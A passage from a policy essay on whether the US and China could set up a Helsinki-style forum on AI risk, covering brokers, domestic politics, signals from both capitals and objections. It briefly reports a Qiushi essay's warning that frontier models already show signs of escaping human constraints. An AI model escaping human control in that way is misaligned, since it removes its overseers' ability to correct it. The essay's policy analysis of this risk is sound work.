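This condition is the furthest from being met. By 1975 West Germany had accepted the post-war borders by treaty, and neither alliance expected to move them by force. In AI, Washington wants to keep a lead that Beijing wants to end. Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that the Trump administration's AI plan is subtitled "Winning the Race" and treats the race as winnable.

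Chinese leaders describe the competition a little differently. Werbach points out that Xi has urged China to lead in AI but has not presented it as a contest with one final winner. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. A government that shared this view would have less reason to gamble on a decisive victory, but it would also be less afraid of losing control of AI.

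Cai argues that the harder the two sides compete for security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Palme's commission made much the same argument about nuclear weapons. Rivals can agree on some precautions without accepting the balance of power, as Washington and Moscow did to prevent accidental nuclear war. Limits that froze one side's lead would be much harder to agree on, and China would have little reason to accept them.

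### Who could broker a deal?

Switzerland is the most obvious broker. It plans to host the next AI summit and recently tried to rescue a deadlocked forum. Singapore has good relations with both powers, but it has a stake in the chip dispute. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

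In the Paris Peace Forum's memo, research institutes in Canada and Europe suggest that middle-sized "AI bridge powers" combine their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models themselves. They have plenty of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If they succeeded, these countries would gain influence but also become competitors, which would make them less useful as mediators.

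The neutrals mostly drafted texts and chaired meetings in the 1970s, and brokers would not need their own frontier models to do the same. Xiao also wants meetings in third countries, where American and Chinese scientists could disagree openly without risking their careers or their ability to travel. European experts have already discussed such measures with Chinese counterparts in unofficial talks. The summary of the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* favours introducing them in phases.

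### Could the leaders carry opinion at home?

Xi faces no election, so this condition mainly concerns the United States. A president who eased chip controls in return for Chinese notices would be accused, much as Ford was, of giving up something concrete for promises. The Republicans have just lost the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster reports predictions that Congress will closely examine how the administration handles chips that might reach China.

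Trump may be better placed than Ford was, because he has built a reputation for toughness on trade with China. But he relies heavily on his relationship with Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge", he told Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries would never have a problem (Ng). The countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a successor might not keep a bargain that rested on a personal relationship.

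### Signs of willingness and refusal

Developers have become more willing to accept limits. A letter first published in July urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and by September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress. In September, Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

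On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on the subject to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. Four days later Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

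There is also evidence of refusal from both capitals. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump's reluctance later that month to add guardrails pointed the same way. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Beijing called some American warnings "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, writes Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

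The *Qiushi* essay argues that export controls destroyed trust and proposes starting co-operation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It does not call for anyone to slow down. Trump rejected global rules in Shenzhen but accepted joint rules with China (EconoTimes), so his position is less contradictory than it looks. Both governments now seem willing to discuss losing control of AI, but neither has offered to give anything up.

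In a post before the September talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions that Washington could partly meet: the two sides would separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would show that its rules also bind American companies. On the second, the Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

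### Objections to a forum

**A government could use the forum to hide cheating.** It could attend every meeting and send the required notices while training a dangerous model in secret. Belarus did something similar when it reassured Ukraine shortly before the invasion of 2022. Supporters can reply that the same government could cheat without a forum, and nobody would then have a right to question it. Sheehan adds that technical talks usually reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot prove good faith. But secret training is harder to detect than a secret military exercise and could matter more, so no participant should give up a safeguard in return for a declaration it cannot check.

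**Diplomacy is too slow.** The Final Act took almost three years, and at the current rate the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about five-hundredfold in that time. Even the *Qiushi* essay says that agreeing on a single technical standard often takes years. This is a good reason not to make every safety measure wait for a comprehensive agreement. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points between government agencies, which could later develop into a more complete crisis system. Sheehan would have each country improve its own safeguards meanwhile, regardless of what the other does. A standing council would be ready to act if an accident suddenly changed both governments' minds.

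**China and the United States could make an agreement on their own.** The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, contends that only these two countries can lead the world towards effective rules. The INF Treaty had only two parties, and an agreement on notifying training runs could start the same way. But a two-party agreement would leave out the countries where Chinese developers rent chips and the several American allies that make equipment chip factories depend on. A wider forum would also continue to meet if the two presidents fell out. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests that the two powers work out the details of the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

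A demand on human rights, such as that China stop using AI for surveillance, would probably end the talks. The *Qiushi* essay contrasts a Western emphasis on the individual with developing countries' emphasis on the public interest and a fair chance to develop. In 1975 the Soviets accepted human rights language partly because Brezhnev badly wanted a summit, but Xi already gets summits without making such concessions. The United States might not push hard on human rights anyway, since Werbach sees its own use of AI in policing and government moving closer to China's.

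Visas, scientific exchanges and shared safety research are more realistic. Xiao considers child protection and AI's effects on jobs among the easiest subjects to begin with. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest methods for keeping models under control, and thinks the United States might gain from doing so even if China did not. The forum could also protect engineers who report a hidden training run, although a promise of protection would be worth little if their own government had ordered the run.
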